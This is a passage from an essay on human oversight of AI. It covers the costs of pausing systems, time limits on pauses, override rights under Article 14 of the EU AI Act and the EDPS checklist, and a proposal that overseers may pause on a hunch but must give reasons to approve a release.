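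Stopping a system can do more harm than letting it run. If a program that warns staff about deteriorating patients is paused, patients could die before it is running again. Stopping an AI agent halfway through moving a hospital's records might leave them in a worse state than letting it finish. In such cases the overseer needs an option short of switching everything off, such as having a person confirm each action. Article 14 addresses part of this problem by requiring that a system halt in a safe state.

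A pause also has to end. If nobody finds a problem within, say, two days, the people who want to restart the system can state what they checked and what they found, and others can inspect those reasons. Extending the pause should require some evidence too. Otherwise a timid overseer, or one with a grudge, could keep a useful system switched off indefinitely. The organisation should record how often each person's concerns turn out to be right, but if it punishes false alarms, people will stop raising concerns.

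Parts of this rule already exist for AI. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to disregard a system's output "in any particular situation", and the article doesn't require them to give a reason. The EDPS checklist includes "stop-the-line" authority, a term from factories where any worker may halt production. An operator with this authority can halt an entire system over suspected systemic problems without fear of reprisal. Suspicion seems to be enough, though the checklist doesn't specify whether the operator must be able to explain it.

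Others have proposed requiring reasons for approval. *Safety Cases*, by Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), argues that AI developers should have to justify releasing a system with a safety case, a structured argument that the system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead, as Boisjoly thought it should be. But an individual overseer could still sign a developer's safety case without saying which parts she had checked. Nobody appears to have combined the two ideas in a single rule for AI overseers that lets them pause a system on a hunch but never approve one on that basis.
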